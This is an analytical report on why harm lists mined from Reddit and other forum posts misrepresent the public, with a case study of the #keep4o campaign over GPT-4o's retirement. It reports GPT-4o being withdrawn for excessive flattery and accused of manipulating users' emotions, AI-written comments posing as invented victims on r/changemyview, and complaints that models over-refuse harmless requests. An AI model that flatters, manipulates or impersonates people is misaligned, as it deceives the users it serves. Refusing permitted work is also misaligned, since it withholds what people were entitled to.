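Sorathiya and Ginde (2026), in *Exploring Ethical Concerns of Mobile Applications from App Reviews*, surveyed 37 studies and found that many focus on privacy and security, while fairness, accountability and safety get much less attention. They attribute this to researchers preferring concerns that are easier to measure. The shortage of findings about unfair apps is therefore weak evidence that users don't complain about unfairness.

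### Companies' own feedback channels

A company may be able to find the conversation behind a complaint, identify the model version and check whether other users had the same problem. Regulators and researchers can learn less from the same complaint because they see only what the company chooses to publish.

Complaints made elsewhere give some idea of how companies' own channels fail. The mother in Utah went to the FTC after she could not find a phone number for OpenAI. The Claude subscriber reported that Anthropic had not answered repeated messages. TikTok reviewers objected that they had only 140 characters to report a harmful post. The user who was assured by ChatGPT that help was coming was worse off, because they believed they had already reached the company. Regulators and app stores receive some complaints because a company's own channel didn't work, and they never see the ones that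 a company resolved.

### People who never complain

To complain about a harm from AI, people have to know that an AI system was involved, know where to complain, and expect that complaining will do some good. Chatbot users know they are using AI, but people assessed by software in the background often don't know it was involved.

When a program trained on biased data refuses someone a loan, the refusal letter may not mention the program. The applicant may blame their income or the bank. Even if they learn about the program, they can't tell from one refusal that it was biased. A job applicant whose CV a program rejected is in the same position, and may not even receive a letter.

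A made-up example shows how much this can distort the totals. Suppose that software wrongly refuses loans to 10,000 people and a chatbot company overcharges another 10,000. In both groups, 20% of those who know that AI was involved also know where to complain, and 10% of these expect a result and file a complaint. If everyone in the chatbot group knows about the AI but only 5% of the loan applicants do, the chatbot group sends 200 complaints and the loan applicants send 10, so the chatbot problem would look 20 times as common.

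A rejected applicant might still complain about the bank, but the complaint wouldn't mention AI. The two public collections of FTC complaints would almost certainly miss it, because they cover complaints about ChatGPT and AI companies.

*Understanding the Relationship Between Firms' AI Technology Innovation and Consumer Complaints* (Ma and Deng, 2026) examines whether visibility matters, using data on 379 large US companies from 2009 to 2021. Companies with more AI patents had more consumer controversies the following year, and the paper reports a stronger link for AI in products than for AI in internal processes. This would fit the loan example, but the labels look swapped, because the paper's description of its method counts patent claims for a "device" or "machine" as processes and claims for a "method" as products. If the analysis used the labels that way, the link would actually be stronger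 for internal processes.

Legal barriers also discourage complaints. Kumar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) had seen no consumer cases about AI in Indian courts when they wrote *AI and Consumer Rights in India*, and they suggest that low awareness and a lack of technical capacity may be the reason. India's Consumer Protection Act also excludes free services, so someone harmed by a free chatbot may have no claim. Borrowers may not know whether to hold the bank, the model's developer or the data supplier responsible.

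Better mining methods can't recover complaints that nobody wrote. Lenders and employers could tell applicants when software played a part in a decision, which would remove the first obstacle to complaining, not knowing that software was involved. To find out whether the software is biased, a regulator would need the decisions, including those about people who never complained.

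## Why the people who post do not represent the public

The people who post differ from the rest of the public, so a mined list can miss the concerns of people who never complain. Some groups are much more likely than others to use a given platform, most of its members write little or nothing, and those who do write hold some opinions back. None of this requires an organised campaign or any intent to mislead.

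### Who uses Reddit

In a survey of 5,511 US adults between January and June 2026, Pew Research Center found that a quarter of them use Reddit at least occasionally. The share varies a great deal between groups:

| | Higher use | Lower use |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 18–29: 40% | 65 and over: 6% |
| Education | College graduates: 36% | High school or less: 12% |
| Household income | $100,000 or more: 36% | Under $30,000: 16% |
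| Place | Suburban: 29% | Rural: 16% |
| Party | Democrats and leaners: 32% | Republicans and leaners: 20% |
| Gender | Men: 27% | Women: 23% |

*Americans' Social Media Use 2025* (Gottfried and Park, 2025) put the overall figure at 26% a year earlier, up from 18% in 2021, so growth seems to have stopped for now.

These figures include people who open just one thread a year. People who rely on the site more heavily are even less typical of the public. Men make up a little over half of Reddit's adult users in the US, but 67% of those who regularly get news there, according to Pew Research Center's *Demographic profiles of regular social media news consumers in the United States* (2025). Only 2% of these regular news consumers are 65 or over. Getting news on Reddit isn't the same as posting about AI, but the pattern suggests that more involved users are less representative.

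Rowe and colleagues accept that their taxonomy probably underrepresents harms to older adults, women, people who don't speak English and marginalised communities. A retired person who wires money to a scammer using a cloned voice, or someone on a low income whose benefits stop after a software error, is less likely to be on Reddit than a programmer whose coding tool has deleted a file. A taxonomy based on posts from a cross-section of the country would probably contain more about scams and benefits, and less about coding tools.

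### How a few people can write most of the text

Activity on a platform is also very uneven. *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (2025) covers about ten million people who comment on Reddit in a typical month. 20% of them write 84% of the comments, and about half comment only once.

Older data from other platforms show the same pattern. In *Wisdom of the Crowd or Wisdom of a Few?*, Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper (2015) found that half the content posted on Twitter over three months in 2009 came from just 2.4% of the people who had posted at all. In a sample of Facebook users from New Orleans, over three years, the figure was 7%. Of the Facebook users in this most active group in the first year, 72% were still in it two years later. An analyst who tracks complaints over time may therefore be following the concerns of much the same people.

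Such figures leave out people who read but don't post. *Disproportionate Voices* (2025), a study of news comments, therefore treats its measures of inequality as a lower bound. In the Twitter data, 71% of users posted nothing during the three months.

To see what this can do to a ranking, suppose ten people each post 30 times about harm A, and 200 people each post once about harm B:

| | Authors | Posts | Share of authors | Share of posts |
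|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm A | 10 | 300 | 4.8% | 60% |
| Harm B | 200 | 200 | 95.2% | 40% |

Harm A leads if the analyst counts posts, but harm B leads by 20 to 1 if they count authors. Rowe and colleagues count posts to rank concepts for the taxonomy and to report the size of each category.

Counting authors instead of posts can hide how often a harm recurs. If the ten people are delivery drivers whose app miscalculates their pay every day, their 300 posts may describe 300 separate losses. If they are repeating one grievance, the extra posts add nothing. There is also little reason to discard prolific writers as unreliable. Baeza-Yates and Saez-Trumper found little relationship between how many film reviews people wrote on Amazon and how helpful readers found those reviews. Publishing counts of both posts and authors lets readers see when the ranking of harms depends on a handful of accounts.

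Heavy users may dominate posts about AI products less than the figures for comments suggest. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) draws on posts by 89,346 users of the main ChatGPT subreddit. They posted 1.53 times each on average, with a median of one, and only 32 posted more than 50 times. By that average, about a third of the posts were someone's second or later. These repeat posts could change the order of two harms with similar numbers of posts, but would rarely reverse a large difference. Posting may be less evenly spread in the taxonomy's other 999 communities, particularly small ones where regulars know each other.

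Even if posts are spread evenly among posters, the people who write them may not be typical of users. In mid-2025, ChatGPT had nearly 8,000 weekly users for each of the 89,346 posters.

### Opinions people keep to themselves

People who do post may still keep an opinion to themselves because they believe the group disagrees, which is called self-silencing. Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann argued in 1974 that self-silencing can spread, because when fewer people voice an opinion, it looks rarer than it is, and this discourages others from voicing it. She called this the spiral of silence.

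Posts can't reveal which opinions their authors withheld, so Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2026), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, surveyed members of political subreddits instead:

1. They had the language model GPT-4 propose 40 controversial topics, such as abortion rights and military spending, with opposing views on each.
2. They removed topics that were unclear, unfamiliar to members or irrelevant to the forum, then picked 11 of the remaining 30 at random.
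3. They showed other members each topic alongside four real ones from the forum and asked which was least likely to appear there. Members chose the generated topic 18.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing.
4. They recruited people who had passed a quiz about the subreddits they belonged to. For each topic, participants chose a view, estimated whether most members shared it, and rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to post it if nobody else had.

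The researchers dropped any view that a participant thought the subreddit shouldn't allow, so the silence they measured was about opinions that people considered legitimate but were still reluctant to voice.

The analysis includes 439 responses about twelve subreddits. When participants believed they were in the minority, they stayed silent in 72.1% of cases. This figure counts any rating of 4 or less as silence, so it includes people who were undecided (a 4 means "neither likely nor unlikely").

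About half the participants would also have stayed silent when they thought most members agreed with them. Zhao and colleagues give the share likely to post in that situation as 47.2% in one passage and 52.8% in another. Being in the minority is thus associated with a rate of silence 19 to 25 percentage points higher.

The sample is small. Its 439 responses came from only 58 people, and the published averages imply that about 100 of the responses concerned a minority opinion. Participants also predicted what they would do, and they might act differently in practice. Still, the direction of the effect is fairly secure, because the effect appeared for ten of the eleven topics and remained after the researchers controlled for how often people post, how strongly they hold the view and how prone they are to censor themselves in general.

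### The political mix on r/politics

Zhao and colleagues also compared what appears on r/politics with what its members believe. Every submission has to link to a news article, so they looked up the political leaning of the outlets linked in 50,000 posts from 2022 and 2023. Of the content they could classify, 74.4% was liberal, compared with 58.6% of the 218 active members who answered a survey.

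The margin of error on 218 people is about 6.5 points, so chance alone doesn't explain a gap of nearly 16 points. Self-silencing could contribute to the gap, and participants were especially reluctant to post minority views on r/politics. Their average likelihood of posting there fell from 3.15 for majority views to 1.68 for minority views, compared with 3.98 to 3.10 on r/conservative.

Other explanations are possible. A few prolific members may post most of the links, and a moderate may share an article from a liberal outlet because it broke the story. Also, about 41% of the links came from unrated outlets. Whatever the cause, an analyst who inferred members' politics from their links would have got the proportions wrong.

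### What perceived diversity and moderation did

Participants rated how diverse they thought each subreddit's members were, and Zhao and colleagues calculated the share of submissions that moderators had removed from each one. After adjustment for other factors, participants rated themselves on average 0.66 points less likely to post a minority view than a majority view. The gap shrank to about 0.37 points in subreddits that seemed one standard deviation more diverse, and grew to about 0.97 points in those with a removal rate one standard deviation higher.

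The researchers had expected the opposite result for removal, because they thought stricter moderators would make people bolder by protecting them from abuse. They suggest that members who see many removals fear that their own comments will be removed too. Users often get no explanation when a post disappears, and may blame the moderators' politics when the post had broken a rule.

Both findings are correlations across just twelve subreddits. Some participants were more willing to post a view where it was unpopular than where it was popular, but only on r/changemyview and r/conspiracy. These two have the highest and lowest removal rates in the study, 41.5% and 16.0%, which complicates the result for moderation. Members of both may expect disagreement, which would be a matter of custom rather than enforcement.

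### Whether the same happens in forums about AI

Zhao and colleagues chose political forums because the theory predicts silence on morally charged subjects. Much of what people post about AI products isn't morally charged. Someone whose chatbot has crashed risks little by reporting it and has no reason to wonder whether most members agree. The 72.1% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to complaints about bugs or bills.

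Other AI harms are much closer to politics. Rowe and colleagues paraphrase a post about discontinued AI companions whose writer objects to people calling companion users "delusional". Others who felt the same loss may have kept quiet to avoid that label. An illustrator who likes image generators also has good reason to stay silent on r/antiAI, and a companion user with growing doubts may not want to raise them among people who are devoted to their companions. Self-silencing could make a harm look smaller or larger than it is, depending on the forum.

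Participants in the Reddit survey said they would upvote 53.3% of the minority opinions that they wouldn't post, so counting votes as well as posts could recover some of the missing support. Some would post from a throwaway account, a temporary second account, which gets the opinion into the data but makes one person look like two in a count of authors. The survey would be easy to adapt to other forums, since the researchers' method of generating topics also produced plausible ones for gaming and basketball forums.

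### What moderators remove

Moderators also change a collection directly, by deleting posts before an analyst sees them. Two harms might each prompt 1,000 posts, one in a forum with r/changemyview's removal rate and the other in a forum with r/conspiracy's. If each forum's moderators removed these posts at their usual rate, 585 would remain about the first harm and 840 about the second. The first would look 30% less common because of the difference in moderation.

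Uneven removal within a forum can do the same if people discuss some subjects more angrily than others. Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz (2024) tested this in *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* on five million political tweets from a representative sample of US accounts. They removed the tweets that a standard tool rated as highly toxic, then measured how far the overall distribution of meanings shifted, using the same kind of numerical representation as BERTopic. It shifted about as far as if they had deleted 4 of the 67 topics at random. Removing individual tweets at random had no such effect.

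Part of the shift might have come from losing insults rather than subject matter. To check, Habibi and colleagues had a language model rewrite the toxic tweets in civil language instead of deleting them. This reduced the distortion, so deletion had removed points that people could have made politely.

This was a simulation on Twitter, and Twitter's moderators had already removed the worst material. Reddit's volunteer moderators also delete spam and off-topic posts, and a collection is better without those. Even so, victims of deepfake pornography or people who have lost their jobs to AI are probably angrier than people with a billing problem, so a filter for toxic language would remove more of what they write.

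### Weighting and its limits

Survey researchers correct an unbalanced sample by weighting, which means counting some people's answers more than others'. Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample.

Suppose that half the adults in a country are under 50, but 900 of the 1,000 people who post about AI are. Among these posters, 20% of those under 50 and 50% of those aged 50 and over name scams as their main worry. The raw result is 230 people out of 1,000, or 23%. Each younger poster gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.56 and each older one a weight of 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. The weighted result is 35%:

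(900 × 0.56 × 0.20 + 100 × 5 × 0.50) / 1,000 ≈ 0.35

Weighting makes the result less precise because half of it now depends on 100 people. The weighted sample is only as precise as an evenly balanced sample of about 360.

The larger difficulty is that the calculation treats older people who post as typical of older people in general. Suppose the country has 20,000 adults, and that those who never post worry less about scams:

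| | Under 50 | 50 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Adults who post | 900 | 100 |
| Posters whose main worry is scams | 180 (20%) | 50 (50%) |
| Non-posters whose main worry is scams | 910 (10%) | 1,980 (20%) |

The true figure is 3,120 out of 20,000, or 15.6%. The raw estimate of 23% was too high, and weighting increased the error. If the people who never post had resembled the posters in their age group, weighting would have given exactly the right answer. No one can tell from the posts which situation applies, because both would produce the same 1,000 posts.

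Most Reddit accounts don't state the owner's age, education or income, which makes it hard to weight their posts to match the population. A language model could estimate these traits from the text, but its errors would carry over into the weights.

Pollsters use weighting too, but they start with a better sample. Gottfried and Park report that, for the 2025 survey, the fieldwork company drew 18,800 households at random from a list of postal addresses and enclosed two dollar bills with the invitation to answer online. Households that didn't respond later got a paper questionnaire and another five dollars. Of the 5,022 people who took part, 2,331 answered on paper and 342 by phone, so more than half did not use the online form. The researchers then weighted the sample to match census figures for age, gender, education and race.

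The response rate was still only 29%, so pollsters also have to assume that people who ignore them resemble those who reply. But pollsters know whom they invited and can keep trying to reach those who don't answer, while people who collect posts have no list of those who stayed silent.

### How a survey's ranking would differ

Zhao and colleagues describe a case in which social media and a poll gave opposite impressions of public opinion. When a racist photo of Virginia's governor surfaced in 2019, condemnation online appeared universal and leading politicians called on him to resign. A poll then found that most Virginians, and Black residents especially, leaned towards his staying.

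A representative survey would probably rank several AI harms differently than Reddit posts do, partly because the pollster chooses the question. User frustration tops the Reddit list, but hardly anyone asked about their concerns over AI would name slow replies or subscription prices. Rowe and colleagues regard many of the frustration posts as routine product complaints and a low priority for policymakers. If the user frustration category were removed, fabrications and psychological distress would top the list.

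Society-wide harms, which are largely missing from the Reddit list, would probably rank higher in a survey. Few people write a post about market concentration, but someone asked about it can answer in seconds, whether or not it has ever affected them. People who have never used a chatbot, and so have no product to complain about, can also answer.

Grief over discontinued AI companions would probably rank lower in a representative survey of the public, or not appear at all. Rowe and colleagues count about 8,500 posts about it, or 1.5% of the total, and more than half come from three of the 1,000 subreddits. Few people in a random sample would have experienced it, and a pollster might never think to ask about it. But the posts showed when the harm occurred, which an annual survey could not have done. They surged in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, and again in February 2026,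 when it retired GPT-4o for good.

Comparing the two rankings directly would mix up the effect of who answers with the effect of what they are asked. To separate the two effects, researchers could ask a random sample of the public whether they had experienced each of the 47 Reddit subcategories of harm in the past year, and how serious it was. The closest study so far is Mittal and colleagues' small survey of agent users, but its participants weren't representative of the public either.

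### One witness or a sample

Defenders of mined lists can reply that much of this bias matters only for ranking harms. A developer needs only one credible witness to detect a harm, whatever that person's age, income or politics. Rowe and colleagues make a similar case when they call their taxonomy a "scouting tool" for deeper research.

A forum can be better than a survey at detecting rare harms. Suppose a fault affects 1,000 of a product's 10 million users. If a quarter of them use Reddit and 1 in 25 of those writes about it, about ten posts will appear. A random sample of 5,000 users has only a 39% chance of including anyone affected.

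This advantage holds even when the people who post are quite unrepresentative of the public. If all 1,000 victims were 65 or over, only about 60 would be on Reddit, but the chance that none of them posted would still be under 10%. The advantage is lost when victims also tend to keep quiet about the harm. If the harm were so embarrassing that each of those 60 people had only a 1 in 250 chance of writing about it, the chance of no post at all would be about 79%.

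Ranking harms by how common they are requires knowing how many people didn't experience each one as well as how many did. Pew's 2026 survey has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so a question in it could show that a harm affecting 12% of adults is more common than one affecting 6%. Post counts can't show which of two harms is more common, even if one has ten posts and the other has 10,000.

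## How organised groups and political factions can capture the result

When analysts rank harms by number of posts, anyone who wants a harm to rank higher has a reason to post more. A result is captured when it reflects the aims of one organised or dominant group but the people who publish or use it present it as the public's view. For example, a hundred delivery drivers can agree to post about their pay without capturing anything, but a company that then cites their posts as the public's view of AI is using a captured result.

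A group can bend a mined list at any of six points:

| Point of entry | How someone can bend it |
|---|---|
| Choice of communities | Start or fill forums where most posts are complaints |
| Posts | Post often, recruit others or run automated accounts |
| Moderation | Delete complaints from one side or about one product |
| Definition of harm | Leave out what the other side objects to |
| Names and ranking | Choose a name that takes a side, or a ranking that rewards volume |
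| Response | Act only on the complaints that suit a company or government |

Four kinds of actor can do this, with different means:

- Committed users care about one subject and post about it often, with or without a plan.
- Political factions disagree about what counts as harm, so they try to influence the definitions as well as the posts.
- Paid or automated accounts add posts that don't come from anyone's experience.
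- The company or agency that runs the analysis chooses the communities, the definition and the names, and may also decide what to do about the result.

### How few people it takes

If 500 people had each posted once a month for 18 months about grief over discontinued AI companions, they would have written 9,000 posts, more than the roughly 8,500 in that subcategory of the Reddit taxonomy.

Rowe and colleagues don't report how many people wrote the 8,500 posts. If the writers posted as often as the average poster on the main ChatGPT subreddit (1.53 times each), there were about 5,600 of them. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, found an average of 9.86 posts per account in a campaign on X, formerly Twitter, to save the ChatGPT model GPT-4o. At that rate, about 860 people could have written all 8,500 posts.

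Getting a harm onto the list takes even fewer people. The 43,000 merged concepts averaged 37 phrases each. A few popular concepts probably account for many of those phrases, so the least common of the 20,000 concepts that Rowe and colleagues kept may well have had fewer than 37. A few dozen posts could therefore be enough to get a new complaint to the model, although the model might still group it under a broader subcategory.

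A group could also get its own forum into the collection. A subreddit needed at least 60 posts of 50 words or more in the sample from May and June 2026 to be considered. Ten people who each wrote six such posts could have met that minimum if the sample included all their posts. If nearly every post was about an AI harm, their forum would have ranked near the top by share of harm posts.

Probably no one did this on purpose, because Rowe and colleagues chose the forums before they published the method. Groups would have more incentive to do it if companies ran the process continuously, as the researchers suggest, and changed their products in response.

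### The protests over GPT-4o

The campaign that Wu studied is a good test of whether analysts can tell a vocal group from a real harm. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and made it the default model in ChatGPT. On 7 August 2025 the company replaced it with GPT-5, but paying users protested and the company restored it for them within days. It removed the model from ChatGPT for good on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

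There is good evidence that a small, organised group wrote much of the #keep4o protest. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag from nine days in August 2025. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and the ten most active accounts wrote 28.1% of the posts. Many were meant to put pressure on OpenAI. Of the 598 posts that were replies, 231 went to its chief executive, Sam Altman.

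Wu's collection is much larger, with 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the posts clear enough to classify, 10.9% were mainly about the campaign itself, such as posts that circulated petitions or kept the issue visible.

When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day (OpenAI, 2026). It also said that it had restored the model in August after feedback from "a subset of Plus and Pro users", and that this feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. A fairly small group of paying customers influenced a product with hundreds of millions of users. By the definition above, this was lobbying rather than capture, because OpenAI did not present those customers as the public.

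There is also good evidence that the harm was real. More than half of the 381 accounts Lai studied posted only once, and removing the ten most active would still leave 1,066 posts. Lai and a second researcher read every post and found emotional attachment to GPT-4o in about 27% and practical dependence on it in about 13%. One person who had used it as a partner in a creative business called its sudden removal "a huge blow to business". Another wished they had been able to say goodbye to their "best AI friend".

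Other evidence doesn't depend on the hashtag. Reddit posts about grief rose sharply in the same two months, and one user complained to the US Federal Trade Commission of shaking uncontrollably after the model was gone. Rowe and colleagues also found smaller rises after Character.AI, a companion service, restricted users under 18 in October 2025 and phased out older models in April and May 2026. These users had lost a different product, so the campaign for GPT-4o can't explain their posts.

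The pattern continued in November 2026, when fans of GPT-5.6 mourned it and considered its replacement inferior, according to *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (Blake, 2026). This is weaker evidence of grief, because people often dislike a new version of software they know well.

People who have lost something have a reason to organise, so campaigning isn't evidence against a harm either. The 0.1% of ChatGPT's users who still chose GPT-4o were also a lot of people. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in mid-2025, which implies at least 100 million on an average day. If the percentage refers to daily users, that was at least 100,000 people a day, or 16 times the number of accounts in Wu's collection.

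Campaigners dispute the 0.1% figure. According to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a report on the campaign by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, one petition objected that ChatGPT had been switching users to GPT-5 automatically and that free users couldn't select GPT-4o. The objection is fair if someone uses the figure to measure how many people preferred GPT-4o, but it matters less if they use it to measure how many were still using the model when OpenAI withdrew it.

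The campaign's size also depends on what its members are asking for. By October 2026, 23,930 people had signed a petition to keep GPT-4o available in ChatGPT, but only 472 had signed one asking OpenAI to release the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for research. Thirty-odd people held a vigil outside OpenAI's offices. An analyst who treated the campaign as one group with one view would miss these differences.

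### Grief or dependence

Another interpretation is that the attachment itself was the harm. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher who warned that a model tuned to people's emotions can influence its users so strongly that they oppose its withdrawal.

 

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* also describes users who relied on GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist and found its successors "cold" and "robotic".

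This concern is worth taking seriously. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recalled this episode as users revolted against the model's retirement. According to 量子位, plaintiffs in seven lawsuits in November 2025 accused GPT-4o of manipulating users' emotions over long conversations. OpenAI has described GPT-5 as an improvement partly because it reduced unhealthy emotional reliance.

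Grief over losing a model and dependence on it need different remedies. If the harm is the loss, OpenAI could give longer notice or keep old models available, but keeping a model available would prolong dependence on it. The same person can experience both, and the Reddit taxonomy has a subcategory for each.

The campaign's demands show why an analyst should separate a harm from the remedy people ask for. Since September 2025, OpenAI had been switching some sensitive or emotional conversations to other models, regardless of the user's choice. Wu found that 20.9% of the posts with a specific demand opposed changes of this kind, including safety mechanisms. A developer that copied the campaign's demands into its list of harms would be listing one of its own safeguards as a harm.

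Wu's percentages are approximate. GPT-4o mini, another OpenAI model, coded the posts, and Wu has so far published reliability tests only for the reasons people gave, not for their demands. On a sample of 200 posts, one person's coding of the six main reasons agreed with the majority of five language models, with a kappa of 0.52 to 0.80.

The wording of the posts suggests that how OpenAI withdrew the model also mattered. In Lai's collection, 27.7% of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice also used the language of rights, compared with 14.9% of the other posts. There was no clear difference between the two groups in the language of grief. OpenAI might therefore have avoided some of the anger by giving users more notice and choice, even if it had still retired the model.

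The posts justify adding an entry such as "distress when a company withdraws a chatbot that people rely on". Expert lists had no such entry, and the evidence for it comes from several products and languages. The posts don't justify ranking the entry high or requiring companies to keep old models running.

### Factions that speak more than others

A political faction can dominate a discussion without central organisation if its members are more willing to join in. In *Ideological differences in engagement in public debate on Twitter*, Gaisbauer, Pournaki and colleagues (2020) studied debate about two events in the German state of Saxony: the state election of September 2019 and clashes with police in Leipzig that New Year's Eve. They sorted users into camps by whose posts they shared, then counted each camp's replies to politicians, media and other prominent accounts.

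| Election data | Left-leaning camp | Right-wing camp |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users who retweeted | 64.5% | 23.1% |
| Share of these users who also replied | 22.4% | 48.2% |
| Share of all replies | 40.5% | 31.5% |
| Share of direct replies | 36.0% | 35.0% |

The remaining users and replies came from a middle group or from people the researchers couldn't classify. Direct replies appear right below the original post, so a casual reader would have thought the two camps were about the same size. The pattern was similar after the New Year's Eve clashes.

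Counting authors instead of posts would barely have corrected this imbalance, which came mostly from how many members of the right-wing camp took part. Those who joined the debate wrote about 5.1 replies each, compared with 4.5 in the left-leaning camp. Among people whose camp was known, the right-wing camp made up 36% of the authors and wrote 39% of the replies.

Whether the right-wing camp was overrepresented also depends on what it is compared with. In the election, the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland won 27.5% of the vote, while the three main parties in the left-leaning camp together won 26.7%. The even split in direct replies was closer to this result than the retweets were. Twitter's users leaned left, and the right's greater activity happened to offset this. Adjusting the replies to match the platform's users would have made them less representative of the electorate.

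A determined minority can also change what other people are willing to say. Vilone and Polizzi (2023), in *Modelling Opinion Misperception and the Emergence of Silence in Online Social System*, simulated a network of 5,000 users. Members of a minority always stated their view, while everyone else stated either their own view or the one most common among their contacts. In one run, the minority made up about 18% of users and just over 80% privately held the majority view, but from what users heard around them, that share appeared to be just under 60%. When users could also stay silent, a few well-connected members of the minority were enough to silence most of the others. The simulation shows that this can happen under plausible rules, but not how often it does.

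### Disagreement about what counts as harm

Members of opposing parties can be equally worried about AI and still want different harms on the list. Pew Research Center found in 2025 that about half of Republicans and half of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. The news coverage described earlier suggests that the two sides often have different harms in mind, even when both call the problem bias.

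The dispute over censorship and hateful content is a clear case. People who complain of censorship argue that a model which refuses a harmless request withholds information from adults, often without an explanation or a way to appeal. They add that a few companies' political assumptions can limit what millions of people are able to ask or write. People who want stricter limits argue that abusive text and images hurt their targets, who never agreed to the conversation, and that a single system can produce them in huge quantities. Both groups describe real setbacks under the definition of AI harm used here, so both harms belong on a list.

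The Reddit taxonomy has a subcategory called "False-Positive Content Moderation and Over-Censorship", in a category whose name includes "Moderation Overreach", but none of its 47 subcategories is specifically about hateful or abusive output. A developer that relied on the list alone would have a reason to loosen its moderation rules and little reason to tighten them.

This difference could have several causes. Existing safeguards may block most hateful output, so users see refusals more often. People targeted by hateful content may not use the forums in the collection, or moderators may remove posts that quote the abuse. The model may also have classified such complaints as discrimination or deepfakes. The post counts can't show which explanation is right.

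Using "false positive" in the subcategory's name also means accepting the complainant's claim that a system blocked something it should have allowed, but a post often doesn't include enough of the blocked material to judge. "Disputed refusals and removals" would be more neutral. An analyst and reviewers from different political backgrounds could then read a sample of the cases and report how often they agreed that the system was wrong.

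Governments also take sides in these disputes. In July 2025, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". His administration's AI Action Plan, published the same day, recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk management framework. Supporters regard those references as political positions that don't belong in a technical standard. Critics reply that false information and discrimination can still harm people after a government stops mentioning these problems.

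Such changes can affect mined lists. Li, Ma and colleagues took their categories from that framework, so repeating their study with a revised version could produce different totals from the same posts.

Other governments define harm differently. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess their effects on elections and civic discourse, which can include misinformation. The Chinese rules of April 2026 treat emotional dependence on a chatbot as a harm to prevent. A company that sells the same model in all three places can't adopt one government's definition without contradicting another's.

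### Fake and automated comments

A count of public comments can be badly misleading when nobody checks who submitted them. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its proposal to repeal net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. The New York attorney general's office concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign for repeal, funded by broadband companies, had produced about 8.5 million of the fake comments, many in the names of real people who hadn't agreed. A 19-year-old student who opposed repeal had used software to submit another 7.7 million under invented names.

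Real people can also produce a lopsided result. Creators' organisations urged their members to respond to the British government's consultation on copyright and AI, which ended in February 2025. Among people who used the online form, 88% wanted AI developers to need a licence in all cases, and 3% supported the government's preferred option. These figures are good evidence of how strongly people in creative work felt, but not of what the public thought, since people with less at stake had little reason to respond.

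Thousands of comments with the same wording used to be one sign of a fake campaign, but language models can now word each comment differently. At the prices Rowe and colleagues paid, under $3 would buy 9,000 different posts of about 150 words, enough to match the whole subcategory on grief. Most of the expense and effort would go into running accounts that moderators don't ban.

A real case suggests that an organised group could plant fake complaints about AI on a forum. Over several months in 2024 and 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,000 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, some of them in the voice of invented people, such as a survivor of sexual assault. The forum's moderators didn't know until the researchers told them. The researchers were testing persuasion, but inventing a victim of an AI system would be no harder.

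It is less clear how much AI-written text is already in the forums. In a 2025 study cited by Rowe and colleagues, Sun and colleagues ran a detector on social media posts. It flagged 1.3% of Reddit posts from January 2022 as AI-written, and 2.5% of those from October 2024. ChatGPT didn't exist in January 2022, so many of the posts flagged from that month were probably false alarms. The figures are also two years old, and models now write more naturally.

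Someone with a real complaint may use a chatbot to write it in a second language, so an analyst who deleted every post flagged as AI-written would lose real complaints too. Lai kept automated accounts in the #keep4o collection, so that study can't show whether critics were right to dismiss some campaigners as bots. In Wu's collection, 12.9% of the posts that made a demand objected to users being called bots, addicted or delusional.

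### When the analyst has a stake

The people who run the analysis have more control over the list than any group of posters. The Reddit taxonomy has five authors, four of whom list Google as their affiliation, and the lead author did the work as a student researcher there. The team used Google's Gemini model and took the posts from a collection maintained by an organisation linked to some of the authors.

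Rowe and colleagues work for Google, which competes with the companies whose users complain. The three trends they examine in detail involve named products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI and the agent OpenClaw, but none from Google. This may be because those products caused the most visible changes in the number of posts. The seed list did include forums about Google's chatbot, and the taxonomy has entries that are awkward for any large AI company, such as training on people's data without consent. Nothing published so far suggests that Rowe and colleagues protected their employer.

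People with a stake in the result can influence a list of harms without being dishonest. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that working in AI safety led them towards harms that a design change could fix. They add that labour economists or environmental scientists might have emphasised different harms. By excluding generic complaints about corporate policies, they probably also removed some criticism of how AI companies behave.

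Companies can also influence which posts exist. The seed list includes both r/replika and Replika's official forum, where the company can remove complaints about its own product. An independent team could compare the complaints on the two forums.

### Defences and their costs

Counting authors instead of posts is an easy way to limit the influence of a few very active accounts. In Lai's collection, the ten most active accounts wrote 28.1% of the posts but were only 2.6% of the authors. Counting authors does little against someone who runs hundreds of accounts, or against a faction whose members are more willing to speak, as in Saxony.

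Publishing the prompts and data lets outsiders look for bias. Rowe and colleagues have released their prompts and plan to release a summary of each post, but not the original text, to protect people's privacy. Extracting concepts from the summaries cost them $39, so a university or a campaign group could repeat that step with another company's model and see whether the categories change. But they couldn't tell from the summaries whether the filter had wrongly excluded a post or a summary had distorted one.

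Publishing the prompts also helps people who want to influence the next run. A campaigner who knows that the filter selects posts expressing distress can present a calm political objection as dread. Analysts could keep some prompts secret, but then outsiders would have to trust the analysts. As a compromise, they could publish the prompts after each run and change them before the next, although this makes it harder to compare results over time.

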